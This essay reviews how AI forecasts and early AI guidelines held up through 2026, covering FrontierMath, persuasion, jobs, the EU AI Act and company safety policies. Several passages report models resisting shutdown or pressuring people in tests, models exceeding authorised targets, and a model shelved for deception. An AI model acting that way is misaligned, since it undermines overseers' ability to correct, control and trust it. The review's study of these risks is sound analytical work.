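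The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades the most prominent public predictions by whether they met their deadlines, while Todd grades a rate of progress. Of the five predictions the ledger had settled by September 2026, only the one about the olympiad came true. The misses included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in 2025. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that Anthropic passed that level in 2026. The ledger's results may not contradict Todd's, because a forecast that comes true a year late at one company can miss its deadline and still be nearly right about the rate of progress.

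### FrontierMath as a worked example

The research group Epoch AI made FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Several groups of forecasters have predicted how AI systems would score on it. One group was 421 people who answered a survey around the start of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports their results. Todd made his own forecasts that August as a member of the expert panel.

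| Forecast | Predicted score | Score reached |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the 421, for the end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Todd, for the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, for 2030 | 97% | 94% by September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI passed his figure for the end of 2026 a year early. He explains that progress had sped up in 2024 and he could not tell whether that would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged the shape of the curve by treating a rise from 2 to 4 percent as equal to a rise from 10 to 12, when it takes about as much improvement as a rise from 10 to 20.

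Extrapolating the trend would have helped only someone who chose the right trend. Before OpenAI announced its model o3 in December 2024, the best score was 2 percent, and afterwards it was 24 percent. Suppose that a year later, with the score at 40.7 percent, an analyst wanted to predict September 2026. The simplest method is to assume that the score keeps gaining the same number of points a month. Another is to work with the odds, meaning problems solved divided by problems unsolved, and assume that they keep multiplying at the same rate. Starting from 2 percent, the odds rose from 0.02 to 0.69 in a year, a factor of about 34. Nine more months at that rate would give

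0.69 × 34^0.75 ≈ 9.6, which is a score of about 91 percent.

| Starting score | Same points each month | Odds multiply at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (before o3) | 70% | 91% |
| 24% (after o3) | 53% | 55% |

The best of these four answers is very close to 94 percent, and the worst is about 40 points too low. All four are reasonable extrapolations from the same record, and choosing between them was much harder then than it is now.

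OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in September 2026. By then, the problems no longer distinguished good models from better ones. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces a replacement made of 68 significant problems that no mathematician had solved as of August 2026. A committee in 2025 could have written a rule that took effect when AI passed 90 percent on FrontierMath. The rule would have taken effect as intended, but drafters who relied on Todd's figures would have expected several years to prepare and had about one.

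### Simon's forecasts, one by one

Charles Simon wrote in 2019 that AGI would arrive in "just a few decades, much sooner than most people think." Nobody can say yet whether he was right, because people still disagree about what would count as AGI. He set the bar only at the level of an average person, which current models come close to or arguably meet. Forecasts in most surveys have since moved closer to his.

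Simon also expected thinking machines to emerge gradually, and in one sense they have, since no single machine marked the change and scores on most tests rose through many intermediate levels. But he was at best half right to conclude that people would have time to adapt, because a school or court that revises its procedures every few years would find recent progress abrupt. When the expert panel's spring 2026 survey opened on April 20, the best model could complete software tasks that take a skilled person an hour and a half, with 80 percent reliability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model.

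Simon forecast that there would be only a few systems, under "the watchful control of human minders". A handful of companies do train the strongest models, but he was wrong to think that the systems would take years to become widespread. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first and promised it to all paying ChatGPT subscribers within days. Live Science (2026), in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on the fluid-flow problem, far too many for people to watch step by step. Simon could have foreseen this from his own point that the valuable part of an AGI would be its content, which an owner could back up and load onto new hardware. He used the point to show that machines would be hard to destroy and didn't consider how easily owners could multiply them.

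Simon also assumed that an early thinking machine would not be directly connected to anything it could use to attack people. He meant physical attack, and most language models do lack robot bodies. But developers quickly gave them other ways to act. OpenAI advertises that its model can operate a computer, fill in forms and install software. Customers wanted products that could do such things, which conflicted with the isolation Simon had counted on as a safeguard.

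Simon's forecast about self-preservation is the most useful one to score, because someone had already published the opposite view. Simon held that the urge to survive is a product of biological evolution and would exist in a computer only "if it were explicitly programmed that way". In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already argued that almost any sufficiently advanced system with a goal would tend to protect itself unless its designers took steps to prevent it. A chess-playing robot can't win games once it is switched off, so staying on serves its goal even if nobody programmed it to survive.

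Simon and Omohundro both reasoned from a system's goals. If those goals determine what the system does, as Simon believed, Omohundro's conclusion follows more naturally than Simon's. Simon's better argument was that developers would discard a system that resisted replacement, because it would have no commercial use.

Test results have contradicted Simon's forecast as he worded it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and at the non-profit Palisade Research placed language models in invented situations where completing a task conflicted with being shut down or replaced. Some of the models interfered with the shutdown or put pressure on the people responsible, although nobody had programmed them to preserve themselves. These results don't fully confirm Omohundro's explanation. The models had learned from human writing, which is full of people and fictional machines that fight to survive, so they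 may have been imitating that behavior rather than calculating that survival would help them complete the task. The situations were also artificial, and many models behaved well in them.

In 2026, OpenAI tested a related tendency, whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. An earlier model, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. If the result holds outside the test, it supports the second half of Omohundro's claim, that designers can counteract such tendencies, and Simon's belief that developers would want to. Designers who had followed Simon's forecast literally would not have tested for self-preservation.

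### Elections, persuasion and jobs

Simon thought AI's ability to sway opinion or manipulate markets was a greater threat than armed machines, and he expected AI to make attempts to control elections through social media "vastly more effective". In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, more than half of the researchers also thought AI increasing misinformation warranted substantial or extreme concern.

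As a capability forecast, this has held up well. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The effect on society depends on how the persuasion reaches people. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

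*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports that 21 percent of American adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the November 2026 elections. As a rough illustration, suppose a chatbot covertly pushed all of them in one direction for eight weeks, and votes moved as much as policy views did in the experiment. Overall opinion would shift by 0.21 × 1 point, or about 0.2 percentage points, which would change only very close races. If they all sat through an openly persuasive conversation instead, the shift would be 0.21 × 21 points, or about 4.4 percentage points, enough to decide many elections. This larger shift is much less likely, because people can walk away from a chatbot that is plainly campaigning, the other side can use one too, and the effect may fade before polling day. A committee that mainly feared hidden manipulation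 would have written its rule against the less persuasive of the two methods in this experiment.

Employment forecasts failed in a similar way. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. In *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, an article critical of AI pessimism, Bolt (2026) reports that Hinton has admitted his mistake and that AI raised productivity without eliminating the jobs. Hinton based his conclusion about the occupation on how well he expected AI to read scans, but radiologists also do a good deal of other work.

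Simon expected "progressively more job displacement" in the short term and possibly an economic upheaval. Measured effects across the US economy are still modest. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports that output per hour grew 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of the range of annual growth over the past two years. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), Gallup found that 53 percent of employees use it at work at least a few times a year but only 16 percent use it daily. Even if AI made each daily user 10 percent more productive, the economy's output per hour would rise by only about 1.6 percent, spread over the years in which they took it up.

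Pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US income in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026). The share is on track to fall below half for a full year for the first time since records began in 1929. This could be an early sign of machines replacing workers, but profits could also be growing faster than wages for other reasons.

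Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. They deserve some credit, though someone who knew nothing about AI and assumed little would change would also have been right. The 421 people in Epoch AI's survey did worse at predicting specific amounts. They expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025, but the total was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated public worry about AI, expecting 2 percent of Americans to call computers and technology the country's most important problem, when about 0.6 percent did.

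### Specialists, generalists and people with something to sell

Across all the settled questions in the 2022 tournament, which also covered climate technology and weapons, specialists forecasting in their own fields were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters. Both did far better than educated members of the public. Specialists did better than superforecasters on the AI questions, and Todd found the same ranking in 2025 and 2026, but this advantage may not last. In the panel's spring 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. Since the previous summer, superforecasters had also raised their estimate of AI's importance in 2040 more than experts had. Superforecasters may have started with too little information about AI and then responded to the evidence faster.

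Individual specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament both failed to beat the very simple methods of assuming no change and continuing the current trend. The median of participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly, for which assuming no surprises works well. That assumption worked poorly for AI companies' revenue in 2025, which grew by a factor of about 4.8. Many respondents in Epoch AI's survey assumed that revenue would double or triple each year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from an up-to-date starting figure.

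A specialist who works for an AI company also has reasons to exaggerate. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes The Economist's suspicion that some of the boldest predictions are partly marketing. Murphy and colleagues found that most of their panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The leaders may have been selling something, as a reader in 2025 could reasonably have concluded, but they had also seen unreleased models and knew their own plans. Todd's comparison suggests that their forecasts were only moderately too early.

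Other incentives favor long timelines instead. *Futures with Digital Minds (2025)*, a survey about computers that might be conscious, raises the possibility that social or professional pressure keeps some experts from expressing short timelines. When Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, people accused him of believing company hype, and he now thinks he underestimated progress. Researchers face milder consequences for being wrong along with all their colleagues than for being wrong alone, which may help explain why so many of them estimated dates that were too late. Todd has an interest too, since the review supports his earlier argument, but he marks several of his own numbers as badly wrong.

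Forecasters' general outlook seems to have affected their accuracy less than one might expect. In Epoch AI's survey, those who thought machines would outperform people at everything by 2030 gave more aggressive benchmark forecasts but were about as accurate overall as everyone else. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models, observes that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. It recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the companies they make predictions about. This would remove one source of bias but would also cut forecasters off from what the companies know, unless the companies had to share it.

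### Which forecasts a rule could have used

Forecasts of benchmark scores up to a year ahead were fairly good when forecasters gave weight to the recent trend. In Epoch AI's survey, four of the five median forecasts were within about 13 percentage points of the actual score, and the fifth, for a cybersecurity test, was 20 points too low. That is accurate enough to schedule work on a rule, for instance to decide whether a regulator should have testing staff in place this year or next.

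Forecasts of dangerous abilities were less reliable. The same people gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025, and it did. A 30 percent chance of a severe hazard can still justify preparing for it, but someone who treated the forecast as a "no" would have been unprepared.

Median dates for distant milestones were too poor to use, but the early tail of the same forecasts was better. In 2023, the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, and a 10 percent chance that they would by 2027. A committee that planned for the median date would have given itself 24 years to draft rules, while one that planned for the 10 percent date would have had four. Machines still can't do every task, but the second committee would now have its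 rules drafted as models solve famous mathematical problems.

Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers that don't depend on dates. They suggest that governments reconsider their plans when AI systems can complete software projects that take several weeks on their own, or when AI automates more than half of AI research. They also warn that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. A trigger tied to one named test could therefore become meaningless before the rule takes effect. It is safer for the rule to describe the ability and let an agency choose the test.

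Omohundro's prediction was good enough to support a specific rule eleven years before Simon wrote. It was conditional, it gave a reason, and it implied that developers could test a system before release to see whether it resists being switched off. Simon's contrary forecast was just as confident and came from an experienced engineer. A committee could have protected itself by noticing that testing would take little effort and do little harm if Simon was right, while skipping the tests could do great harm if he was wrong.

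The record gives much less support to rules that depend on predicting the size of a social effect. If hospitals had followed Hinton's forecast, they would have ended up short of radiologists. Researchers have begun to collect better forecasts of this kind. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters what would follow if AI reached certain levels of ability in AI research. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) presents forecasts about the US economy. Until enough of these forecasts can be checked, a government worried about jobs has better reason to measure displacement every quarter and prepare help that starts when displacement rises than to adopt a rule that assumes how many people will lose their work.

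## Guidelines written for advanced AI before it arrived

Several groups wrote rules for the AI they expected before anyone could check these forecasts. The rules began as single-sentence principles and now include company policies with numerical thresholds. In November 2026, one company announced that it had reached one of its thresholds.

### Three clauses from the early principles

It is hard to prove that a principle changed what somebody did, but it is easier to check whether anybody has made a sacrifice that fits it.

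In the first clause, Goertzel and Pitt advise keeping AI's early self-improvement slow and closely supervised. They foresaw a real concern, since AI now does a growing share of the research that produces better AI. But there is no sign that any developer slowed down because of the clause. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building its own successors. His company had not slowed down by then. The 2012 list also advises, in its ninth item, developing advanced AGI "sooner not later", before people who care less about ethics can rush ahead, and any company in a race can cite that against the advice to go slowly.

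The two researchers also thought it unlikely that governments would ban AGI research, either before or after an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that would make human-level AI look close to everyone. Before it, they argued, officials could not tell dangerous research from ordinary software. A workshop of a dozen AGI experts had recently tried to devise tests for telling them apart and reached no definite conclusion. After it, countries would be competing and could hide their research more easily than a nuclear test. ChatGPT was arguably such a moment, and no major government has banned AGI research since. The researchers also thought it absurd that a government would restrict the narrow AI already in use, but they were wrong. The European Union has banned some uses of it and regulated others.

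The second clause comes from the Asilomar AI Principles, which AI researchers drew up in 2017 at the conference centre where biologists had met in 1975. One of the 23 principles calls for "planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact" for the risks of AI systems, especially catastrophic ones. Conn (2017), in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, asked six researchers and philosophers about it. The philosopher Patrick Lin thought "commensurate" too ambiguous. He imagined a catastrophe that would affect everyone but had a probability of 0.000001 percent. If it would kill all eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is

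8,000,000,000 × 0.00000001 = 80.

Planners could give this risk very different priorities and all say they were following the principle. One who goes by probability would ignore it, while one who goes by severity would put it ahead of everything else. One who multiplies the two would give it the same priority as a ferry accident. If that planner also counts people who might live in the future, and there are a million times as many of them, the expected toll rises to 80 million.

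Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that effort should depend on how much good it would do, so a smaller risk that people can reduce may deserve more attention than a larger one they cannot. Dan Weld of the University of Washington endorsed the principle but feared it would distract people from less intelligent systems with more power to act. He pointed out that a trading program lost Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes, while the much cleverer AlphaGo could not hurt anyone. None of the six named a decision that the principle would change, and its wording is too vague to show that a company has broken it.

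In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) assumed rather than argued that superintelligence might arrive this century, and asked how this should change people's existing priorities. They call the result a "vector field" because it gives a direction of change from many different starting points. For example, they think people should care more about international cooperation, whether they now care a little or a lot. Two of their aims are to increase the quality-adjusted effort that goes into AI safety and to avoid a race in which developers neglect safety research and refuse to accept delays.

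This approach allows people with different politics to agree, but it recommends a direction of change without an amount, so a government could satisfy it by hiring one more safety researcher. The worry about races later influenced a decision, though perhaps not as Bostrom and colleagues would have hoped. In 2026 Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It gave this as its reason for no longer promising to make its models acceptably safe regardless of what competitors did.

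### What the EU's draft law missed

The European Commission proposed its Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT launched. The draft sorted AI systems by the use their provider designed them for. It would have banned a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring by public authorities. It set requirements on data, documentation and human oversight for systems with listed high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants or marking exams, and few or no requirements for most other systems.

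A language model can rank job applicants, mark exams and write poems, though its developer may not have designed it specifically for any of these tasks. Under the draft, a small firm that turned such a model into a recruitment tool would have been responsible for the whole system, including training data it had never seen. The model's developer might have had no obligations, despite knowing far more about the model.

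The drafters expected to get some things wrong, so they let the Commission add high-risk uses without a new law, but only within eight areas listed in the draft, such as education, employment and law enforcement. The Commission could have dealt with an unexpected use in one of those areas, but not with a product that had no fixed use.

Negotiators noticed the gap before the public did. In November 2021 a compromise text from the member governments mentioned general-purpose systems, mainly to exempt them. In December 2022 the governments instead agreed to extend some of the high-risk duties to these systems. After ChatGPT became popular, the European Parliament pressed for duties on the underlying models. The final Act of 2024 has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which requires developers to document how their models work and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes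 that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

A threshold based on the number of operations partly solves Goertzel and Pitt's problem, because an official can apply it without deciding what counts as AGI. The number of operations is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, and better training methods could produce the same abilities with fewer operations, but the Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

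The EU could repair the law fairly easily, partly because it was still a draft. If the EU had adopted it in early 2022, lawmakers would have had to reopen it within months, and companies that had already spent money on complying might have resisted the changes.

The rules written furthest in advance have had the most trouble. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, from August 2026 to December 2027 for some and from August 2027 to August 2028 for others. One reason was that the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. By then, the duties on general-purpose models, which lawmakers added in response to an existing product, had applied for almost a year. The amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of real people, a use that the 2021 draft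 had not prohibited.

The high-risk rules may still have been right, since biased recruitment software is a real problem and the drafters understood it well. But predicting the harm correctly did not produce the standards and trained officials needed to enforce a rule against it.

### Safeguards tied to abilities that no model has yet

AI companies have written a different kind of rule, called a frontier safety framework, for their most capable models. Each framework describes abilities that would be dangerous and the safeguards the company should have by the time a model has those abilities. Because the safeguards are tied to abilities, the company does not have to predict a date.

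Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four such thresholds. One is reached when AI can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science or engineering degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage. The response includes filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who can bypass the filters, payments to people who find weaknesses in them, and security against theft of the model.

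The company had planned these protections, which it calls ASL-3, before it needed them. It first applied them in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not confirmed this. This is good evidence that a prepared rule can work. The filters cost money to run and sometimes block legitimate requests, but if the company had waited for proof, that proof might have come only from an attack.

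Eight days earlier, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. The standard had already not covered highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state, and the new version also did not cover any other sophisticated insiders or any other insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic explained that weapon-makers were more likely to get help by tricking the filters than by stealing the model, and that few employees would be capable of stealing it. This may be correct, but outsiders can't tell whether the company changed its mind about the risk or found the original standard too hard to meet.

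### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Another threshold covers AI that automates or dramatically speeds up the work of large teams of researchers. Anthropic focuses on AI research in particular, because faster progress there could bring all the other dangers quickly.

Under the July 2026 version, a model meets the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. The other way to meet it is "dramatic acceleration", for which Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI's overall capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. It must also be plausible that automated research is largely responsible, so that progress is likely to speed up further.

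The policy illustrates doubling with an example. Suppose developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods in a year, which together amount to a ninefold increase. At double the rate, they would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Making every researcher twice as productive might not achieve this, because experiments would still have to wait for computers.

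Anthropic clarified this definition twice. The February 2026 version referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean twice the progress or twice the productivity, so in April the company specified progress. In July it decided that AI would not meet the threshold by merely offsetting a slowdown. For example, progress might have fallen to half its usual rate, perhaps because computing power stopped growing, if AI tools had not kept it at the normal rate. AI would then have doubled the rate compared with what would have happened without it, but Anthropic excluded this case because the two influences might continue to cancel out. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect a runaway process, but it also means that AI could do half of the work of improving AI without meeting it.

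Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the company's models as of 15 July. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) notes that the company said it had not yet met the threshold but was less confident about this. The public version gave no figure for the speedup in progress beyond saying it was "not yet" 2. According to Brinsa, the private version, which the evaluation group METR was allowed to read, was more doubtful. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

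METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but suggested that they might already have crossed the threshold. In May METR (2026) had criticised the February risk report more severely, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions.

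METR published its own study on the same day in November as its review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. Evaluators equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They compared how fast the company's models had improved since October 2025 with how fast they had improved from March 2024 to October 2025.

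| Analysis | New rate as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, from Anthropic's own capability index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR concluded, with high uncertainty, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

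The interval in the first row extends well below and well above 2. It implies a roughly 40 to 55 percent chance that the true figure is above 2, depending on how one treats the interval's asymmetry. So the measurement could not show whether Anthropic had met the threshold, even though METR had unusually good access. The comparison period also differs slightly from the one in the policy, which refers to the fastest sustained progress without significant help from AI. If AI was already helping in 2024 and 2025, the speed-up by the policy's standard would be larger.

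The public cannot settle the matter either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Publishing that evidence would help the public judge, but it might also speed up the process that the threshold is meant to catch.

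*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces Anthropic's wording through the documents it filed for its stock market listing. In an earlier filing, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it stated that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. The day before, in the technical document for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

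The announcement was possible because the policy's wording is "observe or expect". If it were only "observe", Anthropic could have waited for a measurement that no method can yet provide. Here specialists made a prediction about their own technology and a rule came into force as a result, which is close to what Charles Simon hoped for in 2019. But a company's prediction about itself is hard to contradict when the data is secret, whichever answer the company gives. The law may have helped, since a company selling shares can be sued for misleading investors.

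### Whether the thresholds moved as they came closer

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he takes such policies seriously but not literally. He expects a company to change or find a way to ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act as if a plainly dangerous model had crossed one even if it technically hasn't. He would prefer companies to keep their rules even when a rule seems silly, because people in a hurry to release a product will always find a reason why it should not count.

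Anthropic records every revision of its policy, so part of this claim can be checked.

| Date | Revision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own no longer triggers stronger safeguards, only more tests | Looser |
| October 2024 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Stricter |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser |
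| February 2026 | Strongest safeguards become recommendations to the whole industry | Looser |
| April 2026 | "Double" refers to progress and not productivity | Harder to meet than on one earlier reading |
| April 2026 | An oversight trust can demand an outside review of risk reports | Stricter |
| July 2026 | AI's contribution does not count if overall progress is not speeding up | Harder to meet |

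The company gives a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. It replaced the self-replication trigger because it had come to think that the abilities it first had in mind were not dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards. A policy that nobody could relax after learning this would be badly designed, and Mowshowitz accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient. But most of the revisions that affected a trigger or a required safeguard made the policy more lenient, and several came shortly before the rule would have mattered. If the company were simply correcting the policy as it learned more, the changes would probably be more evenly split between stricter and more lenient, though a handful of changes at one company is too little evidence to settle this.

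The February 2026 change matters most because it altered what happens after a model crosses a threshold. Under a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy such a model only if the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The policy now separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For automated research, Anthropic's own plans include ambitious security projects, complete logs of its AI development and regular checks on how its models behave. The industry standard is that companies should have a strong argument that nobody could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, even with the backing of a powerful state. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to meeting that standard alone.

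Anthropic does promise to delay development in two situations: when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and when it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments that it has not yet matched. Neither situation is likely, because several companies are closely matched and have little trust in each other. The July text also requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model past the research threshold. But it applies this test to each model, so a company that expects its next model to meet the threshold might not need a review of the current one.

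Anthropic therefore announced that it had met the threshold instead of redefining it to avoid meeting it, but by then the announcement obliged the company to do much less than it would have two years earlier. The policy now serves more to warn of risks than to limit them. A warning is still useful if somebody else can act on it, and Anthropic itself thinks that outside bodies should decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

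### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI provides a better example of a company standard that stopped a release. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reports that the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

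The company gave up a product launch in a very competitive market. The delay was short, because it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. But nobody could have been sure of that in September. Outsiders do not know exactly what the standard was or how far the model missed it, and commercial reasons may have contributed to the decision.

OpenAI needed much less foresight for this rule than Anthropic did for its research threshold. OpenAI had to predict that some future model might deceive people, which Steve Omohundro's reasoning about self-protecting machines had made plausible years before. It could then test each finished model and compare the result with a standard, whereas Anthropic had to estimate the speed of an entire research programme and compare it with the speed expected without AI's help. A committee choosing a trigger should prefer one it can detect by testing a single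 system.

### Rules for minds that may not exist

Guidelines about AI consciousness face a different difficulty, because nobody knows how to tell when an AI is conscious. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) describes the disagreement. A team of neuroscientists, philosophers and AI researchers compared existing systems with six scientific theories of consciousness and found no strong candidate. Goldstein and Schwitzgebel applied one of these theories and argued that some AI agents built on language models may already be conscious if the theory is correct. In a survey, 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public estimated the chance that AI would have subjective experience by 2034, and the median estimates were 25 to 30 percent.

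Experts would therefore disagree about when a rule that starts "when AI becomes conscious" takes effect, and some would say it should apply already. The philosopher Jonathan Birch avoids this problem by proposing that governments act on evidence and prepare protections for any "sentience candidate", meaning something that credible science suggests may be able to feel pleasure or suffering. Somebody still has to decide which science is credible, but a committee can do that. Britain already has a standing committee on animal sentience, set up under a 2022 law.

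Another solution is to write rules for the researchers. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Butlin and Lappas, 2025) proposes five voluntary principles. Organisations should study AI consciousness mainly to prevent suffering and understand the risks. They should try to build conscious systems only if this would serve those aims and they can limit any suffering, and they should proceed in stages. They should share what they learn unless it would help irresponsible people, and avoid overconfident public claims. Organisations can follow this last principle without knowing whether a machine is conscious. A company would break it today by announcing that its chatbot had feelings, or that it certainly had none.

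Nobody enforces the principles, and it is hard to find a decision they have changed. Some companies have taken small steps of their own. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic let two of its models end persistently abusive conversations, partly in case the models' welfare matters. The feature has almost no downside if the models feel nothing, which is probably why the company could adopt it without first settling whether they do.

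Rost tried to measure how ready countries are for the possibility of sentient AI. Rost's index scores 31 jurisdictions from 0 to 100 on six subjects, including law, research and the preparedness of professions such as medicine and journalism. Britain came first with 49, the average was 33, and no jurisdiction reached the 60 points needed for "moderately prepared". Every jurisdiction scored higher on research than on the preparedness of its professions, by about 34 points on average.

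These numbers are less reliable than they look. Language models produced the initial scores, and advisers then reviewed them rather than scoring independently and blind. The Netherlands' score ranged from 30 to 50 points across repeated runs. The paper states that the United States stayed in the same tier every time, but the country's lowest score was 38.5, below the tier's minimum of 40. Some points also have little to do with sentience. Mexico got the highest mark for policy mainly because its legislators had proposed many AI laws, and China did well on institutions because of ethics committees that exist for other purposes.

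A more basic problem is that nobody can check whether a high score helps, because no society has yet had to respond to an AI that most experts consider sentient. By contrast, researchers can compare an index of earthquake readiness with the damage after earthquakes. The finding about professions is still useful, because people will claim that chatbots are suffering whether or not it is true, and telling doctors and lawyers what to do when that happens would take little effort.

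### How much evidence to wait for

These cases bear on a wider dispute about acting before the evidence is in. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that people should not base drastic policies on speculative forecasts. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly. They also think estimates of the chance of catastrophe are too unreliable to justify burdensome restrictions. They especially oppose limiting powerful AI to a few trusted companies, because this would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They recommend building society's resilience, its ability to absorb and repair harm from any source, through measures such as better computer security, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. These would help whichever forecast turned out right.

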